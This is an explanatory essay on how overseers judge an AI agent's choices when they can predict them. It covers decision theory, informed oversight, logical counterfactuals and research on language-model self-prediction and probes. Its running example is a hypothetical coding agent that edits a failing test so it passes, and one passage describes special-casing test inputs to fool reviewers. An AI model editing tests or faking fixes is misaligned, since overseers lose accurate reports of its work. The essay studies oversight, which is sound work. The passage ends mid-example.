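# Judging an agent's choices when the overseer can predict them

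## What an overseer compares when it judges a choice

Judging a choice means comparing it with something else the chooser could have done. A manager who faults an employee for finishing a project late has in mind an earlier date on which the employee could have finished it. People and programs make the same kind of comparison when they score the behaviour of AI systems to train them, test them or decide how far to trust them. These judges often know a lot about the system. They may have its source code, read its internal activity while it runs, or run copies of it on the same task. With that knowledge they can sometimes predict what the system will do. The better they can predict its choice, the fewer alternatives they have to compare it with, because the other things the system "could have done" were, as far as they can tell, never going to happen.

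An agent here is the system, person or program whose choice is being judged. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems an agent faces when it is part of the world it acts on, describes the standard model of an agent, which comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the exchange repeats. The agent's policy is the rule that determines each action from all the earlier actions, observations and rewards. A neural network has a policy even though nobody wrote the rule down.

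The overseer is whoever scores, grades, tests or blames the agent for its choice. The word appears in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about a human, Hugh, and a program, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. An alternative is an action the agent did not take, which the overseer compares with the one it took. A standpoint is the information the overseer uses to make the comparison, which may be what the agent had when it chose or what the overseer has now.

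### A coding agent and a failing test

Suppose a software team gives a coding agent some work, and one of the project's automated tests fails. A test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the result against an expected value. The agent can find and fix the bug, report the failure and stop, or edit the test so that it passes. The overseer who will score the work has a predictor built from the agent's past behaviour and internal activity. The predictor forecasts that the agent will edit the test, and the agent does.

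When the agent edits the test, the natural verdict is that it should have taken one of the other two actions. Any overseer who scores a choice afterwards knows what the agent did, but that knowledge alone does no harm, because the overseer can imagine the moment before the choice, when all three actions were open. An overseer with a predictor can't do this, because its information already showed at that moment that the agent would edit the test. So "it should have reported the failure" cannot mean that the agent had a fair chance of reporting it, and the overseer has to mean something else.

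### Three readings of "it should have done otherwise"

On the outcome reading, the sentence means that another action would have turned out better, judged by all the facts, including those the agent did not have. Suppose the team had changed the way its shop rounds prices, and the test still expected the old figure. Then there was no bug, and correcting the test was the best thing to do, so the overseer has no complaint on this reading.

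On the information reading, the overseer judges whether another action was better given the information the agent had. Suppose the team agreed on the new rounding rule in a meeting and nothing in the code reflected it. A failing test usually indicates a bug, so the agent had good reason to report the failure. Editing the test was a bad choice given what the agent knew, even though it turned out to be right.

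*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, makes the same distinction with the Miners Problem. Someone must decide which of two mine shafts to block without knowing which one the miners are in. Given all the facts, the best choice is to block the shaft the miners are in. Given only what the person knows, the best choice is arguably to block neither, since a wrong guess would be disastrous. Blocking neither can therefore be what the person ought to do, even though it is never the best choice given all the facts.

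An overseer who judges choices using knowledge the agent lacks can teach the agent to gamble. In Christiano's essay, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes its overseer, Hugh, knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives a rating of 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to any other, Arthur expects 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for staying put, so it drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh base the ratings on which action was best *ex ante*, before the outcome was known. He also suggests that the ratings reflect the stakes, with a very bad rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and a small penalty for needless caution. At a 1% risk, Arthur stays off the bridge if the penalty for a collapse is more than 99 times the penalty for needless caution.

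The *ex ante* remedy is harder to apply in the coding case because the overseer's extra knowledge is about the agent it is judging, whereas Hugh's is about the bridge. Hugh can set aside what he knows about the bridge and still have two open options to compare, but the overseer would have to set aside what it knows about the agent.

On the policy reading, the overseer compares rules instead of single actions. If the agent in the story had good evidence that the test was obsolete, editing it would be the best action on the agent's information. But a policy of editing tests whenever the agent is fairly sure they are obsolete may still be a bad one, because the team could no longer tell what a passing test means. There is also a practical reason to judge policies. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that reinforcement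 learning, in which a program learns from rewards, usually selects policies, because the value of one action depends on how the agent will handle the situations that follow. He adds that the best policy and the best individual action sometimes differ even when the overseer can evaluate each action in isolation.

The policy reading works best with prediction, because an overseer can compare two policies while predicting both of them perfectly. But a program with a different policy is in a plain sense a different program, so the comparison is no longer about the same agent. *Third-person counterfactuals*, a technical post on idealised agents, discusses this problem. It separates first-person what-ifs, which an agent considers while deciding, from third-person ones, which someone else considers when asking whether the agent should have acted differently. An earlier proof that a certain decision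 procedure was optimal relied on third-person what-ifs about whether another agent would have done better. According to the post, that question is easier to analyse than whether a different action by the same agent would have led to a better outcome, but the second question "seems to be what we really care about". The policy reading may therefore be enough for a company choosing between two coding agents, but not for an overseer who wants to know whether this agent made a mistake with this test.

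### Why an overseer would be able to predict the agent

Most writing on AI oversight concerns an overseer who knows too little. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), on the use of AI agents for safety research, warns that optimisation will concentrate the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and that some of the agents' solutions may rest on arguments humans cannot evaluate. The coding agent could exploit a gap in its overseer's knowledge by writing a "fix" that recognises the test's input and returns the expected value. An overseer who sees only that the tests pass would give the fix a high score.

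Christiano's answer is to require that the overseer know everything the agent knows, and Oesterheld assumes the same in his model so that the overseer can set proper incentives. This requirement is usually called informed oversight. A wiki entry on *informed oversight* describes one way to meet it, which is to show the overseer the agent's thought processes along with its action. The overseer can then use all the agent's information if it understands something about how the agent's mind is built.

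What would it take for an overseer to be better informed than an agent? In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano rejects the simplest test, greater accuracy on every question, as unachievable: even someone who learns a true fact will almost certainly move the wrong way on some claims. His definition uses trust instead. Let E stand for the expectations of a third party, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the agent's. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's, from the third party's point of view, if for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs

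E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

Suppose the third party learns that the overseer estimates the damage from a patch at about x, and that the agent estimates it at about y. Under the definition, the third party expects about x. In the practical version of the scheme, the overseer also receives the agent's computation as a hint. For a neural network, this hint could include access throughout training to its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its activations (the values inside it as it runs).

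The definition covers every bounded quantity, including one that is 1 if the agent edits the test and 0 if it does not. Christiano notes that the definition becomes "particularly tricky" when X is related to the behaviour of either party, as a prediction of the agent's choice is. It is also hard to define what it means for a program to know something. In one of his examples, a program outputs 1 for the number 113327 and "would have" output 0 if that number had been composite, so an observer might conclude that the program knows the number is prime. But arithmetic fixes whether 113327 is prime, and Christiano doubts whether anyone can make this kind of what-if precise. An overseer may therefore need such what-ifs to establish what the agent knew, before it considers what the agent should have done.

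An overseer can know everything an agent knows and still be unable to predict what it will do. But the tools of informed oversight tend to provide both kinds of knowledge, because an overseer who has the network's weights and input can run the network. If the output involves chance, the overseer can run the network repeatedly to estimate the probability of each action. If the output is deterministic, the overseer may be able to derive the action, much as the robot in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* simulates its own source code after acting.

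Some researchers pursue prediction as a goal in its own right. ARC, an organisation that does theoretical work on alignment, hopes to estimate from a network's weights how often it will fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to appear in test runs. It then hopes to train the network until the estimate is acceptably small. The method is far from ready for a coding agent. One of ARC's best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network, more efficiently than sampling does. The algorithm is accurate on average over random weights, but a trained agent's weights are far from random. If this work succeeds, overseers could forecast rare behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

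### Conditioning, intervention and Newcomb's problem

An overseer has two ways to suppose that the agent acted differently, and they often give different answers. It can condition on the action, which means treating it as news and updating every belief the news bears on, including beliefs about what led to the action. Or it can intervene, which means setting the action to a from outside and leaving its causes as they were. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(a). *Causal decision theories* illustrates the difference with the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Someone who learns that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy will still believe that Kennedy was shot, presumably by somebody else. But to work out what would have happened if Oswald had not fired, we keep the world the same up to his decision and change only that decision, in which case Kennedy may well live.

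In the coding case, suppose the agent tends to fix easy bugs and to edit the test when the bug is hard. News that it had fixed the bug would be evidence that the bug was easy, so an overseer who conditions will make fixing look cheap. Under an intervention the bug stays as hard as it was. Conditioning also has a formal limit. Probability theory defines the probability of a state S given an action A as

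P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A),

which has a value only when P(A) is not zero. If the overseer is certain that the agent will edit the test, the formula gives no answer about the other two actions. An intervention involves no such division, but the overseer then needs a causal model that it can trust for an action it never expects to see.

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the action, so the best action is the one the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they bring about, so facts that the action cannot influence keep the same probability whichever action the agent is considering.

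The standard case in which the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the payoffs:

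| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor is right 95% of the time. The evidential value of taking only the opaque box is then 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and that of taking both boxes is 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. Evidential decision theory therefore favours taking one box, and with these payoffs it does so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theory favours taking both boxes at every level of accuracy, because the money is already either in the opaque box or not, and the second box adds $1,000 in both cases.

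Philosophers have argued about the problem for more than fifty years without agreement. Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so almost always leave with a million. Defenders of taking both reply that those people got rich because the predictor gave them better options. They add that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever was in it. The friend is in effect an overseer who uses the outcome reading, and on that reading everyone who takes one box makes a mistake.

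An overseer that judges the agent's policy instead of the single choice can reach a different verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a causal decision theorist can accept that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, since the predictor would respond to it. The same theorist can still hold that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. On this view, a person who takes both boxes and finds $1,000 had the wrong policy but chose the right action.

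Some philosophers think an agent should take one box if the predictor is perfectly reliable, because the choice is then between a million dollars and a thousand. The encyclopedia, following the philosopher Howard Sobel, replies that an agent who takes one box and receives the million would still have done better by taking both. That outcome is the $1,001,000 in the table, which an agent can get only if the predictor is wrong. Causal decision theorists think the comparison makes sense anyway. An overseer who was certain that the coding agent would edit the test, and who says that it should have reported the failure, needs them to be right that such comparisons make sense.

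## Whether an outside observer can predict a choice better than the agent

In the coding story, the overseer knew beforehand that the agent would edit the test. The verdict depends partly on whether the agent knew it too. If the agent had no idea what it would do, all three actions were open from its own standpoint, and an overseer who judges by the agent's information can still compare them. If the agent could foresee the edit as well as the overseer could, judging by the agent's information doesn't help. Intuitively, the agent should be the better predictor, since it has access to its own thoughts as well as the public record. But some philosophers hold that a person who is still deciding cannot predict the outcome at all, although everyone else can.

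### The betting argument

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the best-known defenders of this view, and Levi coined its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions. On the weak thesis, an agent that is choosing does not assign any of its options a probability of one or zero. On the strong thesis, it assigns them no probabilities at all. Neither thesis limits what observers can predict, and Levi also lets an agent predict the choices it will make at other times. So on the strong thesis, the overseer could assign the edit a probability of 95% while the agent, as it chooses, cannot assign it any probability.

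The case for the strong thesis rests largely on bets. Suppose a ticket pays 200 if it rains, and an agent is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90. The agent's betting rate for rain is 90/200 = 0.45, and the argument assumes that the agent's probability for rain is also 0.45.

Spohn's version, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, shows that an agent has no betting rates for its own actions. Suppose the coding agent values editing the test 4 units more than reporting the failure, and is offered a ticket that pays out if it reports. If the ticket costs 10 and pays 15, the net gain of 5 exceeds the 4 units it gives up by not editing, so the agent should buy the ticket and report. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to payout, but its net gain is only 2, so the agent should decline it. Because the agent's willingness to bet depends on the net gain and not on the ratio, it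 has no betting rate for reporting, and no probability either if probabilities are betting rates.

Rabinowicz replies that the agent should buy the first ticket only if it is sure that it would then report the failure. To be sure of that, the agent must be certain that it will choose rationally. If it can also work out which option is rational, it will be certain that it will not take the others, which the weak thesis rules out.

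Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, treats the bet and the action as a single choice. Suppose editing is worth 10 to the agent and reporting is worth 6, and the agent can pay a price C for a ticket that pays 5 if it edits. It then has four options:

| | Buys the ticket | Declines the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the test | 10 + 5 − C | 10 |
| Reports the failure | 6 − C | 6 |

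At any price below 5, the agent's best option is to buy the ticket and edit. At exactly 5, this option ties for best. The agent will therefore pay up to the full stake, so its betting rate is 5/5 = 1 and it is certain that it will edit the test. Under Levi's version of the weak thesis, an agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing it fully believes rules the option out. Reporting fails this condition, so editing is the only option left. Levi objects that principles of rational choice would then never have anything to exclude, though he does not call this a contradiction. He would rather give up the probabilities.

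Rabinowicz objects that the table shows what the agent would pay for a package, whereas a betting rate should show what it would pay for the ticket alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve out and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if there is any doubt about the swerving. Similarly, an agent that pays 5 for the ticket and then decides against the edit loses 5, and it could not have gained anything by buying the ticket. Levi answers that the package is itself one of the options, so the agent has no reason to doubt that it can carry it out. He adds that an agent that considers the ticket alone has stopped deliberating about the edit and can therefore predict it.

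Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, and concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates. An example in Hájek (2016), *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, strongly supports this conclusion. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be far less confident if a million dollars depended on it, because the stakes could keep him awake. The bet would change how likely he is to fall asleep, so it can't measure the confidence he had before it was offered.

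Bets on one's own actions interfere with the choice in the same way. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the problem to Frank Ramsey's 1926 model of belief, which defines degrees of belief by the gambles an agent accepts. In that model, a bet on what the agent is now choosing just adds a fixed bonus to one of the options. An overseer who wanted the coding agent to forecast its own choice would have the same problem, because rewarding it for correctly forecasting the edit would also reward it for making the edit.

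Rabinowicz describes a wager that avoids the problem in principle. The agent commits to trading a ticket on its own action, with stake S and price C, and the other party decides whether the agent will buy or sell. If P is the agent's probability for the action, buying is worth PS − C and selling is worth C − PS. An agent that has no idea which side it will get, and judges the commitment by the worse of the two, will accept only if neither value is negative, which requires P = C/S. The commitment gives it no motive to act either way, so P doesn't change. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, and that any hint of which side it will get gives the agent a motive again.

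Levi moves from the agent's certainty that it will not report the failure to the conclusion that reporting is not an option for it. This step matters more to an overseer than anything in his argument about tickets. Hájek rejects it because someone who is certain they will choose the red wine can still choose the white. Levi applies the step only to the agent's own beliefs. If it also held for observers, an overseer who was certain of the edit would have to say that the agent had no other option, and "it should have reported the failure" would be false or empty. Hájek adds that an agent can be certain it will choose rationally and still need time to find out which option is rational. A coding agent with a difficult bug is in that position for most of its run.

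### Two ways of knowing what one will do

Spohn has a simpler argument that does not need bets. A decision maker takes the act it likes most, however probable or improbable the act was, so the probability makes no difference to the choice. Rabinowicz thinks it can make some difference, because an agent may save effort by giving little thought to options it is unlikely to take. The decision theorist James Joyce agrees with Spohn that such probabilities cannot justify an action, and he considers "I am likely to do this, so I should" always bad reasoning. But he thinks the probabilities help to cause the action. On Joyce's account, as Liu and Price present it, an agent that comes to see an action as better grows more confident that it will decide on it. Beliefs about one's own decisions tend to make themselves true, so the growing confidence is evidence for itself rather than wishful thinking.

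Joyce concludes that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do. He calls this the evidential autonomy thesis. Under this thesis, the agent may predict its own choice, but it may also disregard the evidence an overseer would rely on. If the coding agent has edited the test in nineteen of the last twenty cases like this one, the overseer should expect another edit, but the agent may set that record aside and ask whether editing the test is a good idea.

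Hájek finds it odd that observers should be allowed to assign a probability to an agent's choice when the agent is not. He writes that the agent gets "to make the news" and "to know it ahead of everyone else." The agent can use everything the observers know, and can also notice a slight inclination in itself that nobody else can detect.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, explain the oddity with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I consider whether it is raining rather than examine my beliefs. Moran calls this transparency and thinks it also holds for actions, so a person who asks "what am I going to do?" answers by working out what to do. Liu and Price imagine a bed and breakfast host asking a guest whether he will have toast today, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is still considering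 the first question, the second only repeats it. The digital assistant on his phone could answer the second question from evidence, because it has no part in the decision and no responsibility for it.

Liu and Price also respond to Hájek's worry that probabilities should not vanish when deliberation starts and return when it ends. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident until lunchtime that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now thinking it over. A constable who reports that she is still 75% confident would mislead his superiors, although she has no other figure to offer. On this view, someone who is deliberating is also in the middle of an update. Liu and Price allow that the old figure could still be called a probability, and they think much of the dispute is about words.

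This doesn't settle whether the observer or the agent would be more accurate, but both sides agree that observers learn what the agent will do from evidence, while the agent learns it by deciding. Before the decision, an observer with a good record of the agent's past behavior can predict the choice better simply because the agent isn't consulting that record. After the decision, the agent knows better than the observer until it acts or announces what it will do, unless someone can read the decision from its internal state.

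### An agent that sees the forecast

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell describes a limit on prediction that applies to observers too. In her example, a machine predicts people's next actions with 99% accuracy. One subject, Bob, is a rebel who does an action if someone gives it a probability below 50% and doesn't do it if they give it 50% or more. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he never sees the result. But when the researchers ask it what Bob will do if they show him its prediction, no answer it can give will be right.

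Askell describes a conflict between two processes. The first, f, accurately predicts the outcome of any process. The second, g, takes a prediction of its own behaviour and does something else. If g can use f, then either f's prediction is wrong or g does what f predicted. The halting problem has the same structure: no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Askell tentatively concludes that full information about an agent may not always yield an accurate prediction, even if nothing in the agent's procedure is random. If so, she thinks it may not be much of a worry, because in these cases the prediction helps to cause the behaviour being predicted.

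The limit applies to forecasts that Bob learns about. A second machine that kept its forecast secret could take the first machine's announcement into account and correctly predict that Bob will do the opposite. So an overseer can know what a rebellious agent will do, provided it does not tell the agent. Bob, however, cannot hide his own forecasts from himself. Askell notes that he could be his own prediction machine, very good at forecasting his actions and inclined to defy each forecast. If he defies his final forecast, that forecast is wrong, and a silent observer can predict his choice better than he can, however well he knows himself.

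### Self-prediction in language models

Experiments on language models mostly avoid the philosophers' problem of predicting a choice while deliberating about it, because a model can predict its behaviour in one run and act in another. Levi would therefore have no objection. The question is then whether the model has privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own states that an outsider with the same public evidence lacks.

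Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) started the current debate with *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model, using examples of the first one's behaviour, to make the same predictions. The first model's predictions were more accurate, although the second should have done as well if behaviour were the only source of information.

The gap could have other explanations. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, so a model could be better at predicting its own outputs without introspecting. The advantage also appeared only after training for the task. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model may simulate the computation that would produce its answer. They accept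 that this would count as privileged access, but not as introspection in the strong sense that interests them, in which a system represents its own states as such. An overseer who only wants to know whether the agent or an outside observer predicts better can ignore that distinction.

Whether an agent can predict its choices better than an outside observer depends on who the observer is. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, define introspection as a process that gives more reliable information about a system's internal states than a third party could get with the same or less computation. They compare a weaker definition to a patient who learns he has a fever by reading a thermometer, which a nurse could also have read. Under their own definition, the agent's advantage depends on how much computation the observer can use. A model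 may need less computation to learn about its own states than an overseer who can run its weights, but its information may be no more reliable.

Their own experiment concerned sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. In mid-2025 they asked four models to write a factual, plain or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the setting. In a second test, models judged the temperature used for sentences that they or other models had written. They did no better than chance, and models judging their own temperature were no more accurate than models judging another model's.

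This result is weaker evidence about choices than it may seem, because temperature acts on the network's output only after the network has computed how likely each next word is. A model could have no information about its temperature and still predict a good deal of what it will do. The experiment does show how a model can seem to report on itself when it is only reading its own text, as any outsider could.

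Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in tests that look directly at internal activity. In one such test, Ji-An and colleagues derive labels from a model's activations as it reads short descriptions of conduct, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words of the input alone, before the network had processed them in context, and these matched or beat the model. Success on the test may therefore not show self-knowledge, even though the labels came from inside the model. Singh and colleagues also shuffled the original labels before deriving new ones, so that the new labels reflected a real but arbitrary direction in the model's activity. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

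A second test is closer to a choice. The prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, for example by giving evidence that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly each belief appeared in the model's activity, sorted the strengths into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. For the belief learned in training, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", and were not told that the prompt contained a conflict, were right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma. On this task, an outside predictor with almost no information about the case did at least as well as the model.

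Singh and colleagues also tested whether models notice when someone tampers with their activations. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that Claude models sometimes detect a concept that researchers add to their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. The two open models that had most clearly reproduced the original result often reported tampering here too, and they still could not separate the cases when the researchers offered "the prompt did it" as a possible answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual, but not that models lack self-knowledge. They also describe a more favourable result from Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to weigh the features of a decision by randomly generated amounts.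 The models then reported those weights accurately, although nobody could have guessed random weights from the question.

### When the agent's own account helps

The best evidence on the agent's side comes from explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers. One question might describe a patient and ask whether he has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer a similar question that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If a₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and a₁ its accuracy with it, the measure is

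(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A predictor that goes from 70% to 79%, for example, scores 0.09/0.30 = 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors, every model's explanations improved accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The scores ran from 11% to about 37%. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations from other models that had answered the original question in the same way. The model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other model was stronger. They take this as a sign of privileged access.

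Song, Hu and Mahowald's objection also has some force here. Two models can agree on one patient for different reasons, and an explanation may reflect the general habits of the model that wrote it without any introspection. This hardly matters to an overseer, because the explanation improves the forecast either way. A more serious limit is that the predictors saw only one earlier answer. An overseer with thousands of the agent's past choices might already know most of what an explanation would add, and the experiment does not measure that.

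Explanations can also make forecasts worse. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An observer who ignored the stated principle and tracked which group the model spared would have predicted the second choice better.

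### Reading a decision before the agent states it

An outsider with access to a model's internal activity can sometimes predict its choice before it gives an explanation. One way is to use a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a property from that activity. Probes have predicted whether a model will call a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, with over 90% accuracy before the model has written any reasoning. Such probes are nearly perfect on some tasks but much weaker on logical deduction. Other experiments from 2026 found that the signal of the decision appeared only late.

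These findings are compatible if tasks differ in how much the choice depends on reasoning. A model can choose to search as soon as it has read a request for tomorrow's weather, but the answer to a logic puzzle depends on steps the model has yet to take, so an early probe may have nothing to detect.

A probe can predict an agent's answer without detecting a decision. The controls that Singh and colleagues used on self-reports show why. If a classifier that sees only the words of the request does as well as the probe, the probe may just be picking up information in the request. In the coding case, a probe might detect that the bug is hard and predict the edit because the agent tends to edit tests when bugs are hard. The prediction could be accurate even though the agent had not yet decided anything. A probe might also detect a first guess that the agent later revises. To show that the signal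 is part of the decision, researchers need at least to change the signal and see whether the choice changes too.

An overseer can ignore the distinction when forecasting, but not when claiming that the agent had already made up its mind or that the reasoning it wrote afterwards was only for show, because accurate predictions alone cannot support either claim.

### Choices on which the outsider is ahead

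An outside observer has the clearest advantage in predicting habitual choices whose cues are visible in the request. An overseer with a long record of the agent's choices can learn which cues lead to which action, and the model's own reports have often not improved on predictions from those cues. Many choices about tools are probably habitual in this way, and so is the coding agent's edit if it reliably follows from a hard bug. The outsider also predicts better when the agent would defy its own forecast, as long as the outsider doesn't reveal the prediction to the agent.

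The agent has more to offer when the case is new and the choice depends on how it weighs several considerations. In such cases, the agent's account of its reasons improves an outsider's forecast more than another model's account does, although the agent's account is sometimes badly wrong. But an overseer can combine that account with the record, and these experiments do not show that an agent predicts itself better than an overseer who has heard everything the agent can say.

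Choices that depend on long reasoning are the hardest for an outside observer to predict, and the agent can't predict them any better until it has done the reasoning. An overseer that can run the agent's program on the same input can finish that reasoning before the agent does. If the choice involves no randomness, the overseer then knows the choice and doesn't need to estimate its probability.

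## Alternatives that the overseer can prove will not happen

By running a deterministic agent's program on the agent's own input, an overseer can prove which single action the agent will take. If the overseer then asks what would have happened had the agent reported a failure instead, it is asking what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it provably does not give. A claim about what would follow is called a logical counterfactual. Philosophers use the broader term "counterpossible" for any counterfactual with an impossible premise.

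A what-if can seem sensible even when its premise is provably false. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. They consider P = NP, the hypothesis that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If it were true, the encryption that protects the internet would fail, and that statement would still seem right if someone proved the hypothesis false. It is hard to find rules that allow sensible what-ifs like this one and exclude absurd ones.

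### Searching for the best action by proof

In *A different angle on UDT*, the researcher Nate Soares describes a procedure that an overseer could use in principle. He calls it GlobalUDT, after updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates an action by supposing that the agent's algorithm outputs it. The overseer starts with two programs. A() returns the agent's action, and E() returns the outcome and may call A() along the way. The overseer also has Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express and prove facts about what programs return. The search then runs as follows:

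1. Take the possible outcomes in order, best first.
2. For each outcome o, go through the available actions s.
3. If PA proves "A() = s → E() = o", return s as the best action and stop.
4. If no proof turns up for any pair, return a default action.

No computer could carry out this procedure in general, because it would have to determine whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein offer the procedure as a definition of the best choice, which practical methods could try to approximate.

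Soares tries the procedure on a program that always returns Low, in an environment that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. We can think of it as the coding agent reduced to its predictability, with High for fixing the bug, Med for reporting the failure and Low for editing the test. The overseer ought to conclude that High was best. But suppose the search considers Med before High. It starts with the best outcome, 3, and checks whether PA proves that Med leads to it. PA does:

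1. A() = Low, as running the program confirms.
2. So A() ≠ Med.
3. Suppose that A() = Med.
4. Then "A() = Med or E() = 3" is true, because its first half is true.
5. Line 2 rules out the first half, so E() = 3.
6. Therefore A() = Med → E() = 3.

The same lines would prove that Med leads to 1, or to anything else. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. The arrow rules out only the case where the left side is true and the right side is false, so a false left side makes the whole statement true. The overseer returns Med and believes that the agent would have received 3 for choosing it, although the table lists 2.

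If the search happens to consider High first, it correctly returns High. But the overseer can misjudge an agent that always returns High just as it can misjudge one that always returns Low. If the search considers Med first, the overseer can prove that Med leads to 3, and it tells an agent that already earns the maximum to do something else.

### A stronger theory makes a worse judge

The procedure does much better on an agent that runs the same search. Let A() apply GlobalUDT, using PA, to its own source code and environment, and take the action the search returns. An overseer that runs GlobalUDT on this agent repeats the agent's own computation, so it will always approve of the choice, and Soares and Fallenstein show that the agent deserves this approval.

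Suppose PA could prove that the agent does not take some action a. By explosion, PA would also prove that a leads to the best outcome, so the agent's search would stop at that outcome. The search could not return a, since PA would then have proved something false. It would have to return another action that provably leads to the best outcome, and the agent would get that outcome because it would actually take that action. If PA cannot rule out any action, explosion does not apply, and every implication the search finds reflects a real connection between an action and its outcome. In both cases the agent gets the best outcome that PA can prove it would get. A better outcome may be available, because PA is sometimes too weak to prove that an action leads to it. The method also does not cover environments that involve chance.

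Suppose the agent considers Med, then High, then Low. It first checks whether PA proves that Med leads to 3. Since Med has a payoff of 2 in the table, PA could prove this only by proving that the agent does not return Med. But then the agent would return Med, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So there is no such proof, and the agent moves on to High, finds a genuine proof that High leads to 3, and returns High.

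That argument for predicting the agent's choice assumes that PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency, so PA cannot reproduce the prediction. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is stronger and proves that PA is consistent, so it can reproduce the prediction. Soares remarks that an overseer using ZFC would recommend bad strategies to an agent that uses PA. In this example, the overseer can prove that the agent does not return Med. If it considers the actions in the agent's order, it therefore "proves" that Med leads to 3, and it advises an agent that has just earned 3 to take an action that yields 2.

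This overseer knows everything the agent knows, as oversight usually requires. It also knows that PA is consistent. That fact has nothing to do with the payoffs, but knowing it spoils the overseer's judgement. The overseer could set the fact aside and judge with PA alone, much as Hugh sets aside what he knows about the bridge. This works here because PA cannot prove what the agent will do. It does not work for the program that always returns Low, because any theory that can prove what the payoffs are can also prove what that program returns.

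### When the agent believes the spurious proof

An agent can be misled by a proof of this kind about itself. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with an agent that wants only money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent looks for proofs about what it would get from each, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0".

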